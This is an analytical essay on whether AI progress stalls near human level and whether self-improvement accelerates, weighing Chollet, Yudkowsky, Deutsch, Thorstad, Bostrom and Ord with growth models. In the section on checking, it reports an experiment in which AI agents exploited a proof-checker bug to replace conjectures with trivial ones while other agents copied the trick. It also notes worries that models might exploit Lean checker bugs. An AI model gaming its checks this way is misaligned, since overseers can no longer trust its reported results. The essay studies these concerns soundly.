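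Yudkowsky agrees with Walsh that the human level is not a special point on the scale of intelligence. But a level can matter if those at that level do the work. For example, a horse's strength has no special place in physics, but farming changed once engines passed it because horses had been pulling the ploughs. People still do much of the research that produces better AI, so a machine that matched them at this research would remove the limit set by their numbers and working hours. This is a reason to expect some change at about the human level, but not a reason to expect an explosive one.

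### Chollet's case against a better brain

Chollet thinks a brain, a body and an environment produce intelligence together. In an interview in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he objects that the idea of an intelligence explosion treats intelligence as a property of the brain alone, "like the height of a building".

His 2017 essay begins its case with children who grow up in the wild. He wrote that without human culture they effectively become animals, and can't acquire language when they return to society. He then turned to people with IQs far outside the normal range. If brains mattered most, these people would solve problems that had defeated everyone else and take over the world, but he observed that they don't. He argued that most human problem-solving happens in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. He expected civilization as a whole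 to build superhuman AI, but thought no single AI would then be able to design something greater than itself, "no more than any of us can".

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky accepted that children raised in isolation develop badly, but denied that this shows how much of human ability comes from culture. He argued that the part of the brain that handles sight also develops badly without light, yet light doesn't contain the instructions for seeing. Light was always there, so evolution never had to produce a visual system that could develop in the dark. Children have likewise always grown up among other people, so their development could come to depend partly on upbringing. That dependence doesn't show that an engineer couldn't design a mind that needs less culture, just as the absence of wheels in animals didn't stop people from building cars.

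The example of isolated children also fits current AI systems poorly, because a language model starts with a large part of the written record. Chollet may be right that civilization supplied most of what such a model can do. But every copy and successor can draw on the same record, so its makers never face the choice he describes between improving a brain and improving a culture.

Yudkowsky answers Chollet's argument from high IQ with an objection taken from Scott Aaronson: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" In the interview, Chollet says that Einstein succeeded because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that many equally gifted people never meet such a problem and remain like Einstein in his days as a patent clerk. This is plausible for people, who can each work on only a few problems in a lifetime. It is less convincing for software, because someone could assign a copy of a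 gifted program to every open problem and see which copies succeeded.

Yudkowsky's main answer is that people differ too little to show what a much better brain could do. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, and it could not have had much machinery that other brains lack. If a complex mental ability needed ten separate genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten. That is too rare for natural selection to strongly favour the genes for their combined effect. Complex abilities therefore tend to be nearly universal in a species, and its members differ mostly in how well the same parts work.

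This is a good reason not to treat the best human as a limit. But if the human range is too narrow to show that better brains gain little, it can't show that they gain a lot either.

Chollet has another argument that doesn't depend on comparing people. He thinks when one part of a system improves, some other part becomes the bottleneck, and wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky found this startling. He imagined speeding up AI researchers a thousandfold while they kept ordinary computers, and suggested that progress might be 50 times faster.

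If researchers spent half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments, thinking a thousand times faster would only double their pace. To become 50 times faster, they would have to spend about 98% of their time thinking, unless they switched to smaller and quicker experiments, as Yudkowsky expected. The two men therefore disagree about how researchers spend their time and how freely they can rearrange it, and outsiders could in principle measure both.

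Yudkowsky also argued that a single agent can sometimes get further than a civilization. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, even though people had studied chess for centuries. In 1999 Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently, since speech carries so little information between them. However, the game was long and hard, and the crowd probably played much better than most of its members could have alone, even though cooperation didn't help in proportion to their numbers.

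### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky asks anyone who argues against superhuman intelligence why the same argument doesn't rule out people being much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and a cleverer chimpanzee would also run into bottlenecks. By his figure, chimpanzees share 95% of their genetic material with people. Yet humans walked on the Moon, even though the smartest chimpanzees could not build rockets.

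Chollet could answer that the gap is mostly culture, since he thinks a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". But culture alone doesn't explain it. Several twentieth-century psychologists raised chimpanzees at home, and the animals never learned to talk as the children around them did. Only a certain kind of brain can take in a human culture, so the gap between the species seems to require both. The comparison therefore refutes the view that brains hardly matter, but it doesn't show that a further improvement in brains would open a second gap of the same size.

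*Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections with short replies, includes two reasons to think AI might not repeat the jump from apes to humans. Katja Grace observes that species share almost no useful information with one another, so our ancestors kept their advances to themselves, whereas inventions spread quickly through human society. The writer rwallace argues that the ancestral ape had a highly developed mind that lacked one capability, the use of symbols, and that gaining it produced an almost discontinuous jump. Computers have always used symbols, so he expects no such jump from them.

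The published reply to rwallace is that calculators handle symbols better than people but cannot rule the world. That misses his point, because a calculator lacks the other abilities that the ape already had. A better reply is that an AI system's abilities can be uneven in a different way. Current models are very good at mathematics but, on the evidence of the TASTE benchmark, poor at judging which research is worth doing. If judgement is the main thing they lack, an improvement in it could have a disproportionately large effect.

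### What brain evolution suggests

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky looked to human evolution for evidence of how much extra brainpower helps. The brain uses about a fifth of a resting adult's energy, and a large head makes birth dangerous. Natural selection should therefore enlarge the brain only while further growth does more good than harm.

Suppose our ancestors' brains had settled at 400 cubic centimetres because the next 100 would have brought four units of benefit for five units of cost. Modern brains are more than three times that size. If the cost stayed the same, the benefit of another 100 cubic centimetres must later have risen above five units and stayed there until the brain reached its modern size. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky summarizes his conclusion that the marginal returns to brain size increased over the past few million years. He presumes that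 the brain's "software" was also improving, so each extra piece of tissue could do more.

The growth of the brain during human evolution is evidence against a natural ceiling at or just below the human level, but it isn't strong evidence. Cooked food and meat supplied more energy, which may have allowed brains to grow even if the benefits of a larger brain stayed the same. Evolution also favours larger brains only if they lead to more surviving offspring. They might have done so by helping people outwit each other, without making anyone much better at understanding the world.

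The most recent evidence supports Chollet's view. Human brains have not grown in the past 10,000 years, yet people invented farming, writing and science in that time. Earlier brain growth may have made this possible, but nearly all technology came afterwards, through culture.

### Deutsch and the threshold

Deutsch thinks we should expect this once a species has crossed a threshold. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that some systems make a "jump to universality", after which they can do everything of a certain kind. A tally system needs new marks for larger numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their positions can express any number. Similarly, every universal computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks people made such a jump when they became able to create explanations, and he calls them universal explainers.

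If he is right, humans can understand anything that can be understood. A superintelligence might think faster or remember more, but people can extend their speed and memory with computers. No mind could surpass ours in the way ours surpasses a chimpanzee's, because chimpanzees are on the other side of the threshold. He therefore sees "no reason to single out AI as a mould-breaking technology", since the world already contains billions of people.

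The argument from universality has the same gap here as in Hassabis's reply to LeCun, because it doesn't account for how long a computation takes. It also doesn't distinguish carrying out a process from understanding it. Someone with a pencil and a few million years could work through every step of a chess program and play its moves without learning why any of them were good. Deutsch needs the further claim that people could always find an explanation for what they had calculated, which may be true but doesn't follow from any fact about computers.

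Deutsch's conclusion about AI doesn't follow, even if people are universal explainers. One reply, in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, is that speed, copying and well-coordinated goals would be enough to transform the world without any new kind of thought. Deutsch's premise also supports the argument from speed. Vinge once asked whether a thousand years of a speeded-up dog's life would add up to any human insight, and the natural answer is no, because speed does little for a mind that can't do the work at all. But if people can understand everything, a machine that thinks as they do, only a million times faster, doesn't have the dog's limitation.

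### What software can do that brains can't

Genewein and colleagues list several advantages that AI systems have because they are software, and expect most of them to grow as computers improve:

- A model can read several books in seconds, and more hardware can make it think faster or consider more possibilities at once.
- Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and current systems have already memorized large parts of the internet.
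- It can move to a better computer, stop for years and resume.
- Anyone with its files can copy it exactly, including what it has learned, and keep a backup.
- Copies can share their experience, and if they are similar enough, they can even pool the changes that learning makes to their internal settings.

The ability to copy AI systems may matter most. A hospital can't copy its best surgeon. When she retires, most of what she knows is lost, and her replacement needs decades of education. If an AI system learned the same skills, its owners could run a thousand copies the next day and shut most of them down when demand fell.

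Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, objected years ago that even a machine needs time to train in each field of expertise. The usual reply is that many copies could gain experience at once and pool it. But Genewein and colleagues caution that watching someone else act can be a poor way to learn how to act. For example, a recording of a driver shows when she braked, but it may not show what she knew that made her brake.

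Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI will stall around the human level, at least if one counts what large groups of AI systems can do together. That qualification matters because adding more systems helps with some tasks more than others. A thousand copies of a model can search a thousand parts of a database. But copies tend to make the same mistakes, and if they all choose experiments badly for the same reason, taking a vote won't correct the error. People who make different mistakes can correct one another more easily. As a disadvantage of software, Genewein and colleagues mention that analogue systems such as brains could in principle use less energy.

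### Go in three days

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a machine passing through the human range is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It started with only the rules, whereas an earlier version, AlphaGo, had started from a large collection of human games. David Silver and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, which would take a person playing three games a day about 4,500 years. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

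For Go, the human level was just a point. The program kept getting stronger as it passed that level, and it didn't need the knowledge that players had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky emphasized that no individual could have done this, since even a great talent who reinvented Go alone would lose to a low-ranked professional. The best human performance was a bad guide to what was possible. He saw no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" couldn't pass the human grasp of science in the same way, since civilization also learned science without a teacher.

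But Go gives a learner unusually good feedback. The rules are complete, so a computer can simulate the game exactly, and every game ends with a definite winner after a few hundred moves. Civilization learned from a world it couldn't restart or speed up, and people often waited decades to find out whether an idea was right. AlphaGo Zero shows how quickly a machine can learn when it can generate its own experience and check its own results, but not how many other subjects allow this.

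Even in Go, the win was less complete than the score suggests. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), researchers trained programs to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a very strong program that had also learned mainly from self-play. This revealed a way of encircling KataGo's stones that it failed to recognize as a threat. One of the researchers, a good amateur player, learned the method and beat KataGo repeatedly without a computer's help. Despite playing millions of games in training, KataGo hadn't learned to handle a strategy that strong opponents never try.

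### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics also provides definite answers, but its problems have no fixed board and seem to require new ideas. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, had been open since 1859. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) estimates that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

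The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled it. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the library's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers then accepted it, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

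Few people had expected it so soon. Shortly before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus still gave a date of about 2035 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The proof nevertheless relied heavily on human concepts. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes it as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov's argument settles a version of the hypothesis in which certain functions replace whole numbers. It depends on *multiplicity*, the number of times a function reaches zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because finding one would be something like differentiating them. Alpöge combined two ideas from a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right place to use them. Claude then proposed imitating multiplicity with a very long chain of theta lifts, an established construction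 in number theory. For a problem about numbers up to X, the chain has about √X links.

Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins on October 6, with a related result that OpenAI had just announced, and ends less than six weeks later. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

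The proof also seems to have required an expert. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, contrasts it in this respect with other recent results. OpenAI released 377 results in October, and Torres reports that most of them came from a single prompt. Those results also relied on human ideas. The mathematician Tim Gowers said that when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, it used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", although he didn't think any human should get credit for the solution. Mathematicians also use one another's work, so this dependence doesn't distinguish the machines from people.

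These results are hard to reconcile with a ceiling at the human level. Generations of excellent mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis with every institution Chollet could ask for, and adding a new kind of problem-solver made the difference. He could fairly reply that the new problem-solver joined a civilization and used its library, proof checker and one of its experts. That is how it happened, but it doesn't support the claim that better problem-solvers gain little.

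### Can people follow the proof?

If Deutsch is right, people will eventually understand the proof, since every step follows rules they invented. So far nobody does. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean version made it worth taking seriously. Alpöge first said the written argument was more than 250,000 pages long, but later said that this was a joke and that it is about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Reading it at ten pages a day would take more than 16 years.

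The proof may get shorter, because Alpöge also guessed that most of its length was unnecessary. Experts have also caught up with AI before, having already worked through OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the subject of Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). So far, AI has produced proofs faster than people can absorb them, which is the kind of difference in speed that Deutsch allows. But if the gap keeps growing, it will matter less and less whether people could have understood each proof given enough time.

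### How much depends on checking?

Lean checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, much as the rules of Go settle who has won a game, so nobody had to understand the argument to know that it was correct. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", and he warns that this includes making better AI. The inference is reasonable for parts of AI research such as writing faster code, where a test takes minutes, but less secure for choosing a research direction, where a test may take months and use many expensive chips.

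A test also has to withstand a system that is looking for ways to pass it. Breitner (2026) describes in *Riemann con leche* how AI models became very good that year at finding bugs in Lean's proof checkers. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had never seen a model do this with Lean unless someone asked it to, but he wrote one of the two formally verified checkers to rule it out.

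The worry has some basis outside Lean. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheats. Engineers can repair a checker for mathematics and prove that the repair works, but nobody has a comparable checker for general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues expect the problem to get worse above the human level, where there are no human answers to compare with.

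### The abstraction barrier

Systems that learn mainly from human work could face a different kind of ceiling, which Genewein and colleagues call the *abstraction barrier*. Under this hypothesis, such systems can absorb and recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones, so anything superhuman about them comes from speed and memory. Alexander Lerchner, the co-author who formulated the hypothesis, argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because something that has experiences must first connect physical reality to symbols.

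They illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment. Suppose someone trained a modern model on the usual amount of text, but the only science in it predated Newton. They think it "highly improbable" that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

They are probably right about the outcome, but the model in their example might fail because it can't form the concepts or only because it lacks the data. The scholars of 1650 couldn't have reached relativity from their libraries either. Their successors needed better telescopes, electrical experiments and more than two centuries. Calculus would be a better test, because Newton and Leibniz could develop it largely from existing mathematics. If a model trained on the same books never invented anything like it, a lack of measurements would be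 a weak explanation.

Machines might form fewer abstractions than people do. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence points out that people think much faster than they can talk, so they have to compress what they know into concepts to share it, while machines that exchange huge amounts of data may never need to. Language models do seem to pick up human abstractions from human text, but it is unclear how far that solves the problem.

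The mathematics of 2026 can't refute the strict version of the barrier hypothesis, which concerns turning raw observations into concepts, because mathematicians had already translated the Riemann hypothesis into symbols before any AI worked on it. Alpöge's account of the proof, as a new and enormous combination of established ideas, is also broadly what the barrier hypothesis predicts. The chain of theta lifts may contain a new concept, or it may be a familiar tool that Claude used on a new scale. Mathematicians will be better able to judge once they have a shorter proof, especially if part of it helps with other problems.

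But the results do show that the barrier, if it exists, is high. Genewein and colleagues suggest that recent benchmark scores may reflect mastery of what people already know how to define and verify. The Riemann hypothesis is within those limits in one sense, since people wrote the statement and the rules for checking it. Yet recombining human concepts was enough to solve a problem that people had failed to solve for more than 160 years. A machine that can only recombine human concepts could still far surpass us in any field where many good combinations remain untried.

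Some evidence also suggests that systems that didn't learn from people can form new concepts. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also taught itself chess. They selected those missing from human games and used example positions to teach them to four leading grandmasters, whose play in similar positions improved. The barrier applies to training on human work, so AlphaZero isn't a counterexample. But it does suggest that learning by interaction is one way around the barrier, as Genewein and colleagues also propose, at least where a computer can simulate the world exactly.

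Outside such worlds, someone has to test new concepts against reality, and thinking faster doesn't speed up chemical reactions or living cells. Genewein and colleagues think this could limit the growth of intelligence to the pace of experiments. They also allow that groups of AI systems might become superhuman even if no single system passed the barrier. Experiments in AI research run on computers, so the field can move faster than biology, but each experiment still takes time and chips.

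## Do smarter systems improve themselves ever faster?

A machine could pass the human level without setting off an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each improvement to speed up the ones that follow, even though researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Economists have long had equations for how growing research effort and increasingly hard problems together affect the pace of progress, and most recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt them.

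### The growth equation

Let A be a measure of how capable an AI system is. The usual starting point is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}$$

The left side is how fast A rises, k sets the overall pace, and r determines how much a better system speeds up its own improvement. If r is 0, a good system improves no faster than a poor one. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed.

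Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year:

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With r = 0.5, the first doubling takes ten months and the second takes fourteen. With r = 1, every doubling takes about eight months. With r = 1.5, the first takes seven months, the second takes five, and each later one takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take exactly two years in total. This is *singular growth*, in which a quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date.

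*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a formula for the latest possible date. When A starts at 1, the formula is 1/(k(r − 1)). With k = 1 per year, this gives two years for r = 1.5, ten years for r = 1.1 and a hundred years for r = 1.01, so a value of r only slightly above 1 might make no practical difference for a long time.

"Ever faster" can refer to absolute growth or percentage growth. With r = 0.5, A rises by one unit a year at first and by two units a year once it reaches 4, but its percentage growth falls from 100% to 50% a year. Thorstad points out that growth rates are usually percentages, and by that standard even exponential growth doesn't accelerate.

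### Deriving r from a model of research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model in which L researchers improve a technology whose level is A:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.74 times as fast, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, every doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that a fixed number of researchers can achieve by 29%. Jones thought that technology had still kept growing exponentially because it allowed the population, and so the number of researchers, to grow as well.

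AI could change this model because better software can directly increase the number of researchers. The philosopher Toby Ord explains this step in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, written for Forethought, and a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues uses it. If AI systems can do research as well as people, research labour is L = C × A, where C is the amount of computing hardware and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. The product is called *effective compute*. For example, if a company has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers, and they find an algorithm that halves the computing each of them needs, the same chips can run 2,000.

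Putting C × A in place of L, and keeping the hardware fixed, gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

This is the first equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β, which means the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, r is 1.3. If β were 1 instead, r would be 0.8 and percentage growth would slow. Some researchers use r for the ratio λ/β, which is also greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

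The derivation works only because A is efficiency. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of copies the chips can run, but nobody knows what doubling intelligence would do to the amount of research labour. Ord says the result is really an "efficiency explosion", which could produce a billion copies of a competent researcher, none cleverer than the first. He thinks the model may be a lower bound, since the copies could also work on making their successors more intelligent. That is reasonable if the model predicts the copies' output correctly, but the copies may need more chips for their experiments, and economists disagree about how far extra labour can replace computing power.

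### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants that AI research may speed up for a while, but doubts this would last until machines were several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. At 2% growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even doubling every two years would take twenty years. Most defenders therefore assume faster growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim is improbable at the outset and so needs strong evidence.

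Past acceleration doesn't show that acceleration will continue, because it often stops. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues modelled world population growth as a hyperbola, the curve that r = 2 produces, which reached infinity in 2026. But growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. The futurist Ray Kurzweil also relies on long historical trends in his case for a singularity, and has met a similar objection. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Modis argued that an S-shaped curve fits the data better than an exponential one, and that the growth of complexity in the universe should already have peaked around 1990.

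Thorstad's main reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back: the easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending led to more than forty new drug approvals in the United States. In the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but the growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

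Thorstad also cites a study of computer chips by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same trend, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself, regardless of who works on it.

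Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but progress also depends on how many researchers are looking for them. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, an increase of more than two-millionfold. If the researchers had been programs whose number rose in proportion to the number of transistors, there would have been more than two million times as many of them by 2014, when 18 times as many were enough to keep up the pace. In Jones's model, λ/β was about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Fully automated research would therefore have accelerated even in Thorstad's best example of falling productivity, if researchers had been the only thing it needed.

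Drugs and crops are different because a new drug doesn't increase the number of chemists, so falling productivity slows progress in those fields unless society pays for more researchers. The examples show that β is above zero, which most models of an intelligence explosion already assume, but they can't show that it exceeds λ. Thorstad acknowledges that defenders often include falling productivity in their models, and he presents it as one of several reasons for doubt.

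Chip research also needed factories, equipment and money. Thorstad next argues that such bottlenecks hold back the whole process and that physical limits eventually stop it. Faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for experiments, so a high λ/β shows only what would happen if labour were the only scarce input.

### His answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis was that a small advantage in design ability let Turing produce the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. The thesis has to hold through every generation up to superintelligence, and one early success can't show that it would. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't link intelligence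 to design ability. It is also unclear whether Turing's advantage in design ability was small. These objections are strong, and they leave the thesis as little more than a hypothesis.

Bostrom divides progress into two quantities:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

*Optimization power* is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I², which gives singular growth, meaning that I becomes infinite in a finite time.

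Bostrom offered several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that a system's intelligence would be easy to increase. People might quickly simplify the first emulation of a brain, or give an AI system the whole Library of Congress to read, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds this plausible but sees no reason to think it would lead to superintelligence. He observes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, although no single person has absorbed it. Bostrom also suggested that one clever insight might be enough, or that a system might become able to improve itself once its general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad thinks these suggestions only restate the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen.

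Bostrom relied on history to support the claim that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, supposing that systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant, since it rose 18-fold for chips, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

Thorstad's conclusion follows if the unit of improvement is a doubling in the number of transistors, but not if it is a single transistor. A doubling in 2014 took 18 times the effort of a doubling in 1971, but it added about two million times as many transistors. The effort per extra transistor therefore fell more than 100,000-fold, which is quite close to what Bostrom assumed. Thorstad would say that intelligence has risen much more slowly than the number of transistors, and he is surely right that computers didn't become millions of times more intelligent. But then the disagreement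 is about how to measure intelligence, and the history of research effort can't settle it.

### Rebooting the singularity

*Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, answers critics such as Thorstad. It separates a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version is better supported and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Ord gives an example of how rapid growth could matter even if it never accelerated. If AI made research ten times faster and then had no further effect, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. The growth curve would keep its shape, but governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond.

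This is a good reply to anyone who uses Thorstad's paper to dismiss the danger. But anyone who gives it concedes much of what Thorstad set out to show, because he was arguing against sustained acceleration.

For the strong version, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson present a new mathematical model and measured values of r from several areas of software. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader checked the numbers against their source, a survey by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and found mistakes. One 90% confidence interval should have started at 0.82, not 0.082. The reader also thought the value for linear programming, a standard method for planning problems, should be 1.077, not 1.51. Kirk-Giannini agreed that the paper needed two corrections, but said he had meant to use a simpler set of estimates, which he trusted more.

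The corrected interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42. Percentage growth slows down at values below 1 and keeps accelerating at values above 1, so the evidence makes strong growth plausible but doesn't rule out a slowdown.

The same reader challenged the assumption that doubling effective compute doubles the number of researchers. The reader argued that a model needs exponentially more computing for steady gains in accuracy, according to OpenAI, and that two copies of one system have the same background and ideas. Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies would work on different tasks. He imagined a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher at a leading lab. A lab has to accept weaker candidates as it hires more people, but every copy would be as good as Ava and could retrain in a new area.

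The reader accepted this for a few copies but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to become "a literal groupthink factory". Both views may be right at different scales. In Jones's model, copies that think alike would lower λ, perhaps only slightly with ten copies but severely with a million. A value of λ measured on human teams may therefore be a poor guide to an AI workforce thousands of times larger.

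### Chollet's claim that progress is linear

In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) rejected both singular and exponential growth. He observed that the number of scientists had grown about tenfold every 50 years during the twentieth century, but physics did not advance noticeably more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, while algorithms were only "a few times better". He concluded that science advances at a steady pace only because exponentially growing resources make up for exponentially harder problems.

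He supported this with a simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 units of effort each, and choose the discoveries that give the most total impact. On average, the first researcher achieves 801 units of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

Chollet's numbers fall much more slowly than the exponential decline he described. If the drop from 801 to 310 had continued at the same rate, the third researcher would have achieved about 120. In this set-up, total impact rises roughly with the square root of total effort until the easy discoveries run out. Until then, doubling the number of researchers raises total impact by about 41%, so an exponentially growing workforce would produce exponential rather than linear progress.

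Chollet then modelled an AI system that rewrites its own code after every discovery. Each discovery speeds up the next but is worth only a fixed fraction of the one before, so the total value of all discoveries has a limit, as in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains. The system's speed depends on this total, so the speed levels off as the discoveries shrink towards nothing. The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion comes from the assumption that the total is limited. Chollet acknowledged that progress might look exponential at first if there were many large discoveries to make.

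In his 2017 essay, Chollet extended the claim to all self-improving systems. Better robots build better robots, larger empires can conquer more land, and richer investors can make more money, yet he thought such systems show linear or S-shaped progress in practice. Yudkowsky replied for MIRI that this is "Falsified by a graph of world GDP on almost any timescale." Investment is also an odd example, since compound interest is a standard example of exponential growth.

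World output is a counterexample to the claim that no complex system grows exponentially, and its growth has even accelerated over the very long run. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) cites Hanson's estimate that the economy doubled once every 250,000 years before farming, whereas it now doubles within a few decades. But output isn't the same as scientific understanding, and Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that science had not sped up recently. He blamed bureaucracy and the need for every new scientist to learn everything from the beginning. A machine might avoid both problems, though he didn't measure how much they slow science.

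Yudkowsky also objected to treating all feedback loops alike. Neutrons in a nuclear bomb and savings in a bank account both form feedback loops, but the bomb's loop takes a tiny fraction of a second. A loop's speed depends on both how long each round takes and how much it adds.

### Generation time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but real AI systems improve in steps, because researchers have to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the *generation time*. If it is always six months, only eight cycles fit into four years. Each cycle might multiply A by an enormous number, but A would still be finite after eight of them. With a fixed generation time, an equation that would otherwise give singular growth produces growth that is faster than exponential but always stays finite.

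Ord proves that singular growth in steps has two requirements. Infinitely many trips must fit into a finite time, and A must eventually pass every level. Exceeding one requirement can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth trip takes 1/n years and each trip multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. A grows extremely fast, but the times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. If the nth trip takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite. Growth is then singular even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to A.

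Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems then take over all the research that keeps this going. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite. *Can Intelligence Explode?* observes that Moore's law would then imply its own breakdown through acceleration, rather than through the slowdown that most people expect.

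Now suppose that no doubling can take less than one month. The first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. This table compares computing speed with its starting level, counting only completed doublings:

| Shortest possible doubling | After 4 years | After 5 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | infinite | – | – |
| One month | 64 | 262,144 | about 1.1 billion |
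| Six months | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Two years (no speed-up) | 4 | 4 | 8 |

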